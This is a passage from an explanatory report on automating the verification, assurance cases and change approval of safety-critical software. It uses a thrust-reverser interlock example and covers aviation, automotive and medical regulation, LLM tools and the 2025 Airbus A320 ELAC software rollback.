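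*ReqToCode* argues that links recovered afterwards can never guarantee completeness, and that developers should build them into the code instead. Recovered links may also hide code that no requirement calls for, which tracing upwards is supposed to expose. For example, a tool that looks for the most similar requirement might link the `bench_mode` line to HLR-12, since both are about deploying the reverser.

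The car-parts supplier AUMOVIO has a simple version of built-in links. Comments in its code cite requirement identifiers, and a program by Zinovyeva and colleagues looks up the full text of each cited requirement. The lookup involves no guesswork, but a programmer can still cite the wrong identifier.

Automatic checks against the regulations themselves are at an earlier stage. *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025) describes ongoing work to put aviation rules into one uniform database, which AI tools could use to look for gaps in an aircraft's compliance data. People first have to confirm that the database reproduces the rules correctly. The researchers expect this to be extremely laborious, so they are testing random spot checks.

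### Arguments written by LLMs

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ISO 26262 requires one, which it calls a safety case. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

For the thrust reverser, the main claim would be that it won't deploy in flight. The argument might rest on the wheel sensors, the interlock logic and a hydraulic valve that stays shut unless the interlock opens it. Specialists call a fact that undermines such an argument a defeater. On the Lauda Air 767, another safety feature could also open the valve, so an argument that relied only on the interlock would have been wrong even if all the evidence about the interlock's software had been right.

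Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA. These proposed using LLMs to write arguments, suggest defeaters or translate parts of an argument into formal notation. Eight included some test of whether this works, but Graydon and Lehman found that none of the tests demonstrated it:

- **Quizzes.** Some researchers asked an LLM about the notation, such as how many kinds of element a diagram can have. The answers are in manuals online, and a person can know the notation without being able to argue well.
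- **Comparisons with human work.** In one test, an LLM looked for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of those on a human-made list. But the test examples were older than the models' training data, so the LLMs may have been repeating what they had read. They were also small academic examples that left out much of what a real aircraft project needs.
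- **Comparisons between LLMs.** These can show which model or prompt comes closest to an example written by people, but not whether the example was worth copying.

Better tests are hard to set up. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang had an LLM re-create the safety case for a self-driving system. They note that confidentiality makes complete real cases hard to obtain. A March 2026 report for ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, lists other difficulties that the NASA study found, including the subjectivity of the people who assess the arguments.

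Graydon and Lehman also doubt that LLMs would save much. An assurance argument is expensive because engineers have to gather data and think about it, and automating the typing doesn't change that. Supervising an LLM is a different task from writing an argument. Nobody knows how well people do it, and it may tempt them to take shortcuts. They conclude that people must supervise the output and that the tools "remain 'experimental'". They want experiments that compare people working with LLMs to people working with cheaper help, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

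The survey covers research up to early 2025. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so the claim that nobody can automate the thinking is now less certain. The concern about supervision remains more convincing, because reviewers may check less carefully as errors become rarer.

*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) asks whether AI would do any better than people. Bloomfield suggests that engineers should justify using AI for now, but may in future have to justify not using it. Bloomfield also distinguishes people who produce a good case because they struggled with it from those who produce one despite struggling. An LLM that takes over the formatting and cross-references removes only wasted effort. If it also drafts the argument, it may remove the step at which an engineer would have noticed a problem, such as a second way to open a valve.

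Boeing is using LLMs for requirements and tests. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (Lalchandani, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which fine-tuned LLMs write high-level requirements as text and low-level requirements as models, following aviation's supplement on model-based development. The framework then derives tests for normal and extreme conditions. The researchers judge these tests by how many planted faults they detect, as in the mutant experiments on avionics.

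Detecting planted faults is a much better measure than resemblance to an engineer's work, because a test either detects the fault or doesn't. But if the LLM changes "lever or switch" in a source document to "lever and switch", the tests could detect every planted fault and still repeat that mistake. The paper's abstract says that the framework reduces manual effort and speeds up certification, but gives no figures.

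*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes having an LLM draft car safety documents from a database that links each requirement, through its code, tests and evidence, to the relevant clause of ISO 26262. According to the paper, an LLM without such a database is too likely to make things up. A draft based on the database could still misdescribe a test result, but a script could at least confirm that the result exists.

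The safest use of an LLM in assurance arguments at present is probably to look for defeaters in an argument that engineers have already written, because they would lose only a few minutes to a bad objection, whereas a bad argument written by the LLM may convince somebody. Graydon and Lehman would still ask how much this adds to an ordinary safety analysis, and at what cost.

### Keeping the evidence for decades

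Airliners and power stations stay in service for decades, so someone may have to rebuild their software, or explain it to an investigator, long after its developers have retired. Companies therefore archive the compiler and other tools along with the code.

An old compiler is fairly easy to keep, because it can run in a virtual machine on a modern computer and will normally produce the same program from the same source. Dmitriev and colleagues ran their tests in containers, which package a program with the other software it needs, to keep the test environment reproducible. Licences can cause more trouble than technology, because a tool that must contact its vendor's licence server may not start once the vendor goes out of business.

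A hosted LLM is much harder to preserve, because the customer never has a copy and vendors often withdraw a version within a few years. Sun and Staron cite changing model versions as a concern for long-term support and the validity of certification. A model that the company runs itself is easier to archive. The 32-billion-parameter model that AUMOVIO tested needs only about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But the original processors will eventually fail, and newer ones may round numbers differently, which can change the text the model generates.

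Whether a company must be able to rerun the model that generated a test depends on what the company relied on for approval. If a competent person fully checked the test, storing the test and the record of that check is enough to support the original approval, and nobody has to run the model again. If the company instead qualified the model and used its output unchecked, storing the output isn't enough, because investigators may need to run that exact model to settle a doubt about the test.

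Even when the output has been checked, the company should keep more than the final text. Suppose that after twelve years someone discovers that the model often misread the word "unless". The company will want to recheck every test that the model wrote from a requirement containing that word, but it can find those tests only if it recorded which model wrote each one, from which version of the requirement and with what instructions. The company should also keep the model's original output and the reviewer's corrections, which show whether the reviewer tended to catch that kind of mistake. These records are easy to save at the time and may be impossible to reconstruct later.

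If a requirement changes and the model that generated the tests is no longer available, a new model may rewrite all the tests with different values and a different structure, so reviewers can't check only the tests that the requirement affects. It is usually better to treat generated tests as ordinary files and edit only the ones affected by the change.

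## Changing software after approval

Editing a test is usually the quickest part of changing approved software. The approval covers a baseline, such as version 14 of the interlock, built with a particular compiler and tested with the procedures on file. If a programmer changes one line, the program becomes version 15, which nobody has approved. Result 203, which recorded the reverser staying shut in the air, applies only to version 14.

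Some of the old evidence remains valid after a change. Reviews of unchanged requirements still hold, and an old test result can still count if the team can show that the change couldn't have altered it. But someone has to work out which evidence is still valid, and a small change can affect a lot of it. Even a new compiler version can produce different machine instructions from the same source code, so tests on the target computer may have to be repeated.

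Showing that a new version is as safe as the approved one can therefore take months, which makes release the hardest of the pipeline's five tasks to automate.

### Integration, delivery and deployment

Web companies can release software many times a day. They rely on three practices with confusingly similar names:

- **Continuous integration:** developers merge their changes often, and a server builds and tests the program after each merge.
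- **Continuous delivery:** every version that passes is ready for release, and a person decides whether to release it.
- **Continuous deployment:** every version that passes goes to users automatically.

Writers use terms such as continuous delivery loosely. For example, *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (Zeller, 2021) describes continuous delivery as a pipeline that runs all the way to production. DevOps is the wider practice of joining software development and operation so that changes reach users quickly.

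Safety standards allow continuous integration. Under DO-178C, a team can run every test after every merge, but it needs qualified tools to claim certification credit for results that no one reviews.

Continuous delivery is allowed but takes a lot of work, because a version can't be released until its evidence is ready. *DevOps in an ISO 13485 Regulated Environment* (Lie, Sánchez-Gordón and Colomo-Palacios, 2020) points out that under IEC 62304, a medical device maker can't release a feature until it has completed all the required activities. The paper also cites a suggestion by Laukkarinen and colleagues that teams use continuous delivery internally and produce the documentation for regulators to inspect. A team could then test every version but complete the formal evidence only for the few it plans to ship.

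Continuous deployment is the main point of conflict between certification and automation. The law on approving changes limits it more than the software standards do. An aircraft manufacturer can't put an unapproved version into service, however good its tests are, whereas a US carmaker can send an update without a regulator's consent.

### A one-line change to the interlock

Suppose a mechanic flips the maintenance switch while the engine is running, and the moving reverser nearly injures a colleague. The manufacturer decides that the switch should work only when the engine is off. If E means "engine running" and `!` means "not", the new line is:

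`deploy = W && (L || (M && !E));`

| Step | What it involves here | Can a tool do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change impact analysis | Find everything that the new line or the new engine signal could affect | Partly automatable |
| Selection of regression tests | Decide which old tests to repeat | Automatable, if the team simply repeats them all |
| Repeated coverage | Measure MC/DC on the new code | Automatable, but people must explain any gaps |
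| Target testing | Run the software on the real computer with a simulated engine signal | Partly automatable |
| Updated documents | Revise requirements, trace links, results and manuals | Partly automatable |
| Classification | Decide whether the change is major or minor | Reserved for people |
| Release | Approve the new baseline | Reserved for people |

**Impact analysis.** The FAA course *Software Change Impact Analysis Policy* (2003) taught engineers to use impact analysis to help classify software changes. A script can follow the trace links from a changed requirement to the code and tests within seconds, but it won't find effects that nobody has linked. For instance, the engine signal comes from another computer, and the specification has to state what happens if the signal stops arriving. If the software reads missing data as zero, it will treat a running engine as stopped and put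 the mechanic's colleague in danger again.

A tool can select the regression tests linked to the changed items, but it will skip any relevant test whose link is missing. If the tests run unattended overnight, repeating all of them is safer and often cheaper than selecting some. Selection still matters for tests that need a pilot, an aircraft or a scarce rig.

Repeating every old test would prove very little here, though, because none of them sets E. It stays at zero on the rig, and when E is zero the new line behaves exactly like the old one, so every test passes without exercising the change.

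MC/DC coverage analysis reveals the gap, because no test shows E affecting the outcome on its own. The four tests that covered the old line need a fifth, with the aircraft on the ground, the lever off, the maintenance switch on and the engine running. Its expected result, "stay shut", has to come from the new requirement.

**Target testing.** The rig can run the new test unattended once engineers have added a simulated engine signal. Somebody has to confirm that this signal matches the real one, including its voltage and delay. Reading the extra input also adds time to every control cycle, and a tool can measure that time on the target computer.

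After a software change, a script can update the version numbers, test results and trace tables in the documents. If the change stops a switch from working while the engine is running, the script can also flag the maintenance manual because it mentions the switch, but a person has to make sure that mechanics will understand why the switch no longer works then.

**Classification.** In Europe, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on airworthiness or other listed characteristics, and major otherwise. Under EASA's rules and guidance on changes, *21.A.90A Scope*, a new version of Level A or B executable code should count as major if its failure could have major or worse effects. The only exception is a parameter change within a range the developer has already verified. The interlock's new line is therefore a major change, although it adds only a few characters.

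If the team had instead lengthened the interlock's filter for brief changes in the wheel signal from 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the original tests had covered filter times from 20 to 100 milliseconds, the software guideline alone wouldn't make the change major. It would probably still be major, because EASA also advises treating as major any change that affects a function with catastrophic or hazardous failure effects.

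A program could apply the rule about software levels, but deciding what counts as an "appreciable effect" takes judgment, and the applicant should consult EASA if in doubt. EASA expects a company's classification procedure to show how it analyses the effects on airworthiness from the beginning, and authorised staff sign the decision.

The applicant must show that both the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules. A pipeline can assemble the evidence, then distribute the files after a person approves the new baseline.

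If the software has good automated tests, most of the remaining work in this example is analyzing the missing engine signal, the realism of the rig and the classification. Faster test runs wouldn't shorten this analysis.

### Who has to approve an update

Whether a company has to wait for an outside decision depends on the product, the country and the change.

| Sector | What the manufacturer can release itself | What needs outside approval first |
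|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in Europe | Changes within the privileges that EASA has granted to the company | Other changes |
| Cars under UN Regulation 156 | Updates that don't affect a type-approved system | Updates that affect an existing approval |
| Cars in the United States | All updates, provided the vehicle still meets the rules | None |
| Medical devices in the United States | Changes too minor to need a new review, and changes within an authorised plan | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

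**Aircraft.** EASA can give a design organisation the right to classify changes and approve minor ones itself. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) extended this right to certain major changes, partly to reduce the administrative burden. UK law has the same structure, as the Civil Aviation Authority sets out in *21.A.97 Requirements for approval of a major change*. Some updates therefore don't have to wait for the authority, but the company must approve them within the terms of its design organisation approval.

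For other major changes, the company proposes how closely EASA should be involved. The company must consider how likely it is to have missed a breach of the rules and how much harm such a breach could do. A manufacturer with a long record of similar changes could presumably argue for less involvement than one changing its first interlock.

The United States tightened its rules after the 737 MAX crashes. A draft FAA policy, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, prevents manufacturers of large aircraft from approving certain changes as minor. These include changes that materially alter what the manufacturer has told the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. MCAS was such a system, and the safety analysis Boeing submitted had understated its power. The FAA adopted the policy in November 2023, according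 to AviTrader's *FAA implements stricter aircraft certification policy following Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2023).

A system for sending updates to aircraft automatically may itself need approval as a major change. EASA gives the example of a new connection between the aircraft's control systems and a less protected network, which counts as a major change if an attacker could use it to create an unsafe condition. A manufacturer therefore has to secure its update channel before using it to send urgent repairs.

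**Cars.** UN Regulation 156 is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its type approval, according to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. Before each update, the manufacturer has to assess and record whether the update affects any approved system. If it does, the manufacturer asks the approval authority to extend the approval.

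The regulation also requires that a car be able to restore the previous software version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted over-the-air update. If installing an update while driving could be dangerous, the car must not be drivable during the installation.

An identification number called an RXSWIN links the software in a vehicle to a particular approval. For example, an inspector could read the number for the brakes and check that it matches an approved version. The UN's vehicle forum has adopted changes connected with a new version of the regulation, the 01 series. According to a document on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* page, updates to cars already on the road under that version require an RXSWIN for every type approval the manufacturer assesses during the update, unless it plans no software updates for that system.

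Approval rules written for new cars don't fit old ones well. If the braking rules change, a carmaker may want to build new cars to the new rules while it repairs the software in cars approved under the old ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to allow separate approvals for registered and new vehicles in 13 UN regulations, while avoiding duplicate tests where possible. An action plan from February 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA*, proposes numbering approval extensions in a way that tracks updates. Regulators are still working out how the system should operate over a car's life.

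US carmakers do not go through these approval steps, but they have to report safety defects and recall the affected cars, even if the remedy is a download. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to change how its Autopilot system checks that drivers are paying attention, and sent the change over the air. After further crashes, the regulator began investigating in April 2024 whether the remedy was adequate.

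The FDA requires a new review for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software, reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

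1. A specific description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

An infusion pump, for example, might use AI to detect air bubbles in the tube. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the detector on new recordings if the new version catches at least as many bubbles in a fixed test set as the old one and raises no more false alarms. If the manufacturer also wanted the pump to choose the dose, that change would need a new review.

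Of these approval routes, a predetermined plan is probably the closest match for continuous deployment where regulators require prior review. The guidance allows for both automatic and manual changes. A pipeline could run the agreed tests and release any version that passed. The manufacturer and the FDA would first have to make the difficult judgment of which changes are predictable enough to approve in advance and which tests would catch a bad one.

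EASA's exception for parameters within a verified range is a much narrower version of the same idea. It works because engineers have already tested the limits of that range. A rule that exempted any one-line change to the interlock would be far too broad, since replacing "and" with "or" changes the interlock's logic in a single line.

### How 6,000 aircraft returned to an earlier version

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The French investigation agency BEA says in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by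 JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

Airbus identified a possible cause in L104, a recent version of the ELAC software. *ATA 27* (2025), Airbus's alert to airlines, says that solar flares could affect a particular type of ELAC running L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. According to EASA, a software update had introduced this susceptibility. Earlier versions for the same hardware weren't affected. L104 was meant to improve safety, as part of an Airbus programme called "Safety Beyond Standard".

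| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The JetBlue aircraft pitches down |
| 28 November | Airbus tells airlines to return to the earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA and the FAA make this mandatory |
| 1 December | Fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still need the change |
| 17 December | Airbus publishes service bulletins for replacing the affected computers |
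| 8 July 2026 | EASA replaces its emergency directive |

The fleet figures come from Airbus (2025). The alert allowed three hours of work per aircraft, so 6,000 aircraft would need about 18,000 hours. On aircraft that could load the software on board, mechanics checked the version, loaded L103+ into one computer, checked it again and then repeated the process on the other. Some aircraft needed replacement computers because theirs couldn't load it. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft it covered might need the change, at a labour cost of $255 each.

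Authorities can act fast when the danger is serious enough. The FAA skipped the usual public comment period, and EASA allowed up to three flights without passengers so that airlines could get aircraft to a maintenance site. Good baseline control helped because mechanics could identify the software by its part number. Even so, Airbus revised its alert twice by 29 November, partly to clarify which aircraft it covered.

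But the software installed in the three days to 1 December was an old version, L103+, which already had its certification evidence and had flown before. The episode therefore can't show how quickly Airbus could have developed, tested and gained approval for a corrected L104. Finding the suspected cause and deciding what to do had already taken 29 days.

Updating the documents also took longer than updating the software. In its alert, Airbus told airlines to disregard some restrictions in the parts catalogue until it could update them. The replacement directive, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), clarified which changes airlines had to make to the flight manual and gave them seven days from 22 July to do so. It also allowed ELAC versions later than L103+, subject to Airbus's instructions.

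The cause remains uncertain. Airbus named solar flares, but SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, reports that no solar proton storm was in progress at the time and that most experts think a cosmic ray was more likely. Either could flip a bit in the computer's memory.

Software can make such a flip more or less dangerous. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how the landing-gear software on the Airbus A380 kept three copies of critical data, so that it could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, guesses that L104 added a function without enough of this protection and without a cross-check by another computer. The NTSB's investigation was still open in May 2026.

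If the guess is right, ordinary regression tests could all have passed, because memory on a test rig rarely changes by itself. Engineers would have needed to flip bits deliberately to expose the problem. Until investigators publish more, it is unclear which test or review should have caught it, or whether a more automated pipeline would have done better.

The Airbus case shows the danger of sending one software version to a large fleet quickly. Up to 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected by the time Airbus issued its alert. Airlines sometimes limit this risk by declining an update. In *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, Ostrower (2026) reports that US airlines avoided updates to the 737 Max's flight-management software because of bugs. With continuous deployment, they could not have declined those updates.

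### Research on continuous certification

Some companies already assemble certification documents automatically during development. Researchers also want to repeat the safety assessment after every change, but most of this work is still at the proposal stage.

Zeller, of Siemens, outlines such a pipeline. People first identify the hazards and write the safety requirements. The pipeline then uses the design to derive a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that could cause each hazard. It generates tests of the safety mechanisms from the tree, runs them and updates the safety case. When engineers change the design, the pipeline repeats these steps.

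With the original interlock, the hazard "deploys in flight" occurs only if the wheel signal is wrong and either the lever or the maintenance switch is on. If an engineer changed the design to `(W && L) || M`, the new fault tree would show that the maintenance switch alone could cause the hazard. The pipeline could flag this even if all the old tests passed. It could warn that the moving reverser might injure a mechanic only if somebody had already listed that hazard.

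Zeller describes how existing methods could fit together, but doesn't report a trial of the whole pipeline. Independent reviewers would still assess the product, the process and the tools. The idea looks most useful for quickly finding out what a change has affected, which took the most thought in the interlock example.

*Towards Automated Continuous Security Compliance* (Angermeir, Moyón and colleagues, 2024) defines continuous compliance as practices for meeting regulatory requirements throughout a product's development. It compares 15 difficulties reported by three companies with earlier research, which supports nine of them. The earlier research also reported other problems, including that producing and documenting evidence took too long. The paper sets out a plan for future research with an industrial partner, and its preliminary evaluation was an interview with one security expert.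 Because it concerns security, it does little to show whether automated safety evidence would earn certification credit.

Lie and colleagues looked for signs that DevOps was already working in medical devices under ISO 13485, the quality management standard. They searched academic papers, blogs, talks and company reports, and selected 26 sources. None gave explicit evidence of an approved quality system that used DevOps. Only one properly described how a DevOps process could connect to the quality system. In that source, a simple document gave teams in India, the United States and Germany a shared set of procedures and linked these to the teams' own quality systems.

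The sources still reported many benefits, and Lie and colleagues concluded that DevOps could be particularly suitable for medical devices. However, much of the material was expert opinion rather than measured results, which weakens this evidence. The search also dates from March 2020. Companies may have gained approval for such systems since then, or may already have had it without publishing the details.

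## What slows automation besides the standards

The main medical standards don't forbid DevOps, yet Lie and colleagues found no explicit evidence of an approved quality system that used it. People often blame such gaps on "resistance", which can mean at least five things: the standard forbids the method, the method costs too much, companies expect assessors to object, they fear being sued, or their own habits and skills don't suit the method.

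The explanations call for different remedies. Rewriting a standard would remove a prohibition, but it wouldn't help a company whose engineers have never written a contract for a proof tool. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The standard forbids the method | A clause that rules it out | Another company has earned certification credit for it under the same standard |
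| It costs too much | Companies adopt it once they have more tests to run or the tools get cheaper | Companies that would clearly save money still don't adopt it |
| Companies expect assessors to object | Companies drop the idea without asking, then adopt it soon after an authority says it is acceptable | Adoption stays low after the authority has said so |
| Companies fear liability | Lawyers or insurers block it for products but allow it for internal work | The company avoids it everywhere |
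| Habits or missing skills get in the way | Teams under the same standard differ widely | Teams with training and management support still don't use it |

Most of the published evidence is weaker than this, because it comes from interviews and surveys that record what practitioners believe the obstacles are.

### What practitioners report

Sun and Staron held group interviews and brainstorming sessions with ten senior experts from four companies, in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. They identified eleven emerging practices and fourteen challenges in using generative AI for embedded software. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 interviews from March and April 2026. It lists six interviewees as working in safety-critical or regulated fields, one of them at a bank. Ferreira and colleagues interviewed 18 experts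 on certification, eight on DO-178C and ten on Common Criteria, a security standard for products such as operating systems and firewalls.

The interviews contain few examples of outright bans. DO-178C supports formal methods and model-based development, but the experts told Ferreira and colleagues that companies use them less than testing because they are expensive and, until recently, couldn't fully replace it. A defence architect in Bosch and colleagues' study described the clearest legal ban. The architect's country requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, but this law doesn't restrict how engineers test a weapon's software. The bank requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems, but this is its own policy rather than a law.

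One of Sun and Staron's fourteen challenges is a "certification gap", a lack of established ways to certify what AI agents produce. The evidence they quote comes from an engineer at one company, who said that they needed to certify agentic systems but that "it's unclear how to do that when models keep changing". Under the ordinary rule on tools, nobody has to qualify an agent if a competent person fully verifies its output. The study doesn't show whether the engineer wanted to skip that check, which would call for a better way to qualify AI tools, or didn't know the rule, which would call only for better information. None of the four companies studied is in aviation, rail or medicine, where approval rules are strictest.

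Developers told Ferreira and colleagues that they often had to teach evaluators about model-based development and simulation, and convince them that the software still met the safety requirements. One developer said evaluators struggle to keep up with the industry because they aren't involved in development. Interviewees also said both developers and evaluators were reluctant to change their practices. This is good evidence that getting a permitted method accepted can take extra work, but it comes from very few people. Of the eight DO-178C experts, five were developers and only two were evaluators.

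An interviewee at a renewable energy company gave Bosch and colleagues this advice: "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it." Boxing it in and proving it is sound engineering, but the advice not to mention AI suggests that this person expects the label alone to cause trouble, whatever the evidence. An aircraft developer couldn't follow that part of the advice, because the plans it submits to the certification authority have to cover the tools that need qualification.

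Experts at three of the four companies in Sun and Staron's study raised legal concerns, mostly about who owns AI-generated code and whether it violates someone's licence. Copyright could be a reason not to ship AI-written code in a brake controller, but it is a weaker reason not to use AI for tests, which usually stay inside the company.

Liability for injuries may also slow automation, because a method that everyone else uses is easier to defend in court. The interviews barely cover liability, but Ferreira and colleagues note that some people expect certification to serve as a legal "safe harbor". The EU's 2024 product liability directive strengthens the incentive to follow the rules, because it treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements. But liability could also encourage automation, because a manufacturer might have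 trouble explaining why it ignored a cheap tool that would have found the fault.

The interviews give the most detail on habits and skills as an explanation for slow automation. Six of Sun and Staron's fourteen challenges are about the company itself: weak incentives to experiment, developers' fears, missing skills, uneven adoption, departments that don't talk to each other, and leaders who want AI but give teams no mandate. At one company, developers hesitated to try AI tools because learning them made the developers look less productive. An engineer there said that some parts of the company were far ahead while internal IT policies blocked others. The standards can't explain that difference if those teams all work under the same ones.

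A practitioner at a software company told Bosch and colleagues that skills, mindset and adoption were a bigger problem than the technology. Another said that AI makes senior engineers much more productive but makes juniors, who can't yet judge its output, less effective, so the gap between them is widening. This could eventually slow automation in safety-critical work too, because the standards rely on competent reviewers, and today's juniors are supposed to become those reviewers.

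Some caution that looks like habit is justified. A consultant who worked on underwater robots said engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled test cycle. In a test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency cut-off.

**Surveys of safety evidence.** In *Evidence Management for Compliance of Critical Systems with Safety Standards*, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2015) surveyed 52 practitioners from 15 countries. Most respondents manually checked whether their evidence was complete and what a change affected. De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) reported a follow-up survey with 97 responses in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*. Little of the impact analysis was automated, and respondents most often complained of insufficient tool support.

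Tools can already do part of change impact analysis, and the standards allow this, but at least ten years ago many practitioners lacked a good tool for it. Tools have improved since, so the surveys are a poor guide to how common this problem is now.

### What the interviews can't show

Small samples can show that a problem exists, but they are poor for measuring how common it is. If one company in five has a problem, a random sample of four companies would miss it 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The companies in these studies also weren't chosen at random. Sun and Staron recruited people who were already working on generative AI, so companies that had rejected it outright had no chance to explain why.

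Counting challenges doesn't show how much each one matters. Six organisational problems might together take up less of a company's time than one unresolved certification question. Practitioners may also be wrong about causes. An engineer who has never proposed a method to an authority can't know whether the authority would refuse it, and it is easier to tell a manager that the standard doesn't allow something than to admit that the team doesn't know how to do it.

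Records of actual proposals would be much better evidence, because they would show how often applicants asked for credit for an automated method and how often the authority refused. Aviation authorities keep such records for individual projects. According to EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024), EASA records unusual certification questions in "certification review items" and the FAA in "issue papers". The authorities can't share these in full because they are specific to a project, but they could publish anonymous counts, although these would leave out companies that never asked.

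### Comparing sectors

Outside approval does not appear to be the main obstacle to automation. If it were, US carmakers, who certify their own vehicles, should automate more of their safety work than aircraft manufacturers do. But the best-documented cases, which are qualified code generators, proofs that replaced unit tests and a formally verified compiler, came from aviation and nuclear power.

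Strict approval requirements may encourage automation as well as obstruct it, because the more evidence a manufacturer must produce, the more it saves by automating that work. Developers told Ferreira and colleagues that the cost of certification had pushed them towards models that let them check requirements before writing code, which also reduced rework. But a carmaker that can automate something without approval has little reason to publish a paper about it, so the published cases may underrepresent automation that needs no approval.

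Of the sources here, only Bosch and colleagues compare sectors directly, and their comparison is about generative AI. Several safety-critical organisations deliberately limited AI to small coding tasks inside components that people had defined, while business software companies gave it much more freedom in development. A supplier of crew-planning software for airlines reported that AI wrote 22% of its production code.

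Regulation may not explain all of this difference. Even without a regulator, a sensible company would be more careful with braking commands, where an error can kill people, than with crew schedules, where an error strands passengers. The sample also included only one architect from the car industry and nobody who develops airborne software. That architect, who works on driver assistance, thought the main problem was a lack of methods for showing that such systems are safe.

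The data are too limited to show whether self-certification leads to more automation. Even a larger survey of carmakers would be hard to interpret, because a company that sells similar cars in Europe and the United States may use one process for both. It would be more informative to compare teams at one supplier that build equally dangerous products, some for customers who need outside approval and some for customers who don't.

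### What a tool costs and what it saves

A common rule of thumb is that verification accounts for at least half the cost of highly critical software, but companies rarely publish the accounts behind it. Estimates from studies of test generation and automated documents allow a rough check. Sun, Brain and colleagues estimated that the low-level tests for a 250,000-line program would take 20,000 working days. At the typical Level C rate cited by Dmitriev and colleagues, about 15 lines per person per day, the whole program would take only about 16,700 working days. Tests can't take longer than the project that includes them, so the two estimates must describe different kinds of project. Even so, they make it very likely that testing is one of the largest costs.

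Qualifying a tool may not save a company time, because qualification takes a largely fixed amount of work, while the saving depends on how much the tool is used. Suppose, for illustration, that qualifying a test runner takes 60 eight-hour working days and that checking a result by hand takes five minutes. Sixty days is 28,800 minutes, so qualification saves time only after 5,760 results.

| Tests per software version | Versions before qualification pays for itself |
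|---|---|
| 200 | 29 |
| 2,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

A company with 200 tests and one release every two years should check the results by hand, even if an outsider might call that resistance to automation. An engineer could check all eight results for the interlock's single line of logic in 40 minutes.

The number of products sold affects automation mostly indirectly. A carmaker can spread the cost of qualification over a million brake controllers, but it can spread the cost of manual checking over them too. Small product runs are a disadvantage mainly because they bring in less money to cover tools bought before the first sale and may not justify many updates. This fits drone makers' complaint that qualification kept them from using helpful tools.

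Buying a qualification pack from the tool's vendor lowers the fixed cost but doesn't remove it. Outside software components bring similar costs. Ferreira and colleagues' interviewees said that suppliers often charge extra for safety evidence, and that the customer usually pays to certify a component that comes without it. Developers of highly critical software therefore tend to avoid outside components, even ones that would save a lot of work.

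### How slowly the rules change

A company that wants an official answer about a new method may wait a long time for it to appear in the standard. DO-178C predates LLMs, and the FAA and EASA still use it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1992 | RTCA publishes DO-178B |
| December 2004 | RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, approve a committee to update it |
| December 2011 | RTCA publishes DO-178C |
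| September 2013 | EASA adopts the new edition in its guidance |
| July 2017 | The FAA issues its current circular on airborne software |
| June 2025 | The FAA lists a further revision of that circular as "potential" |

The 2013 date comes from EASA's *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013). The possible revision appears in an FAA status report (2025), which links it to DO-395, a planned document on commercial software, open-source software and service history. None of those topics is directly about AI tools that write tests.

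Developers don't have to wait for a new edition, since the FAA and EASA can accept other methods. But EASA approves these product by product. The applicant has to make the whole argument alone, and approval for one product doesn't bind the authority on the next. Most companies with a delivery date will choose the method they know the authority accepts.

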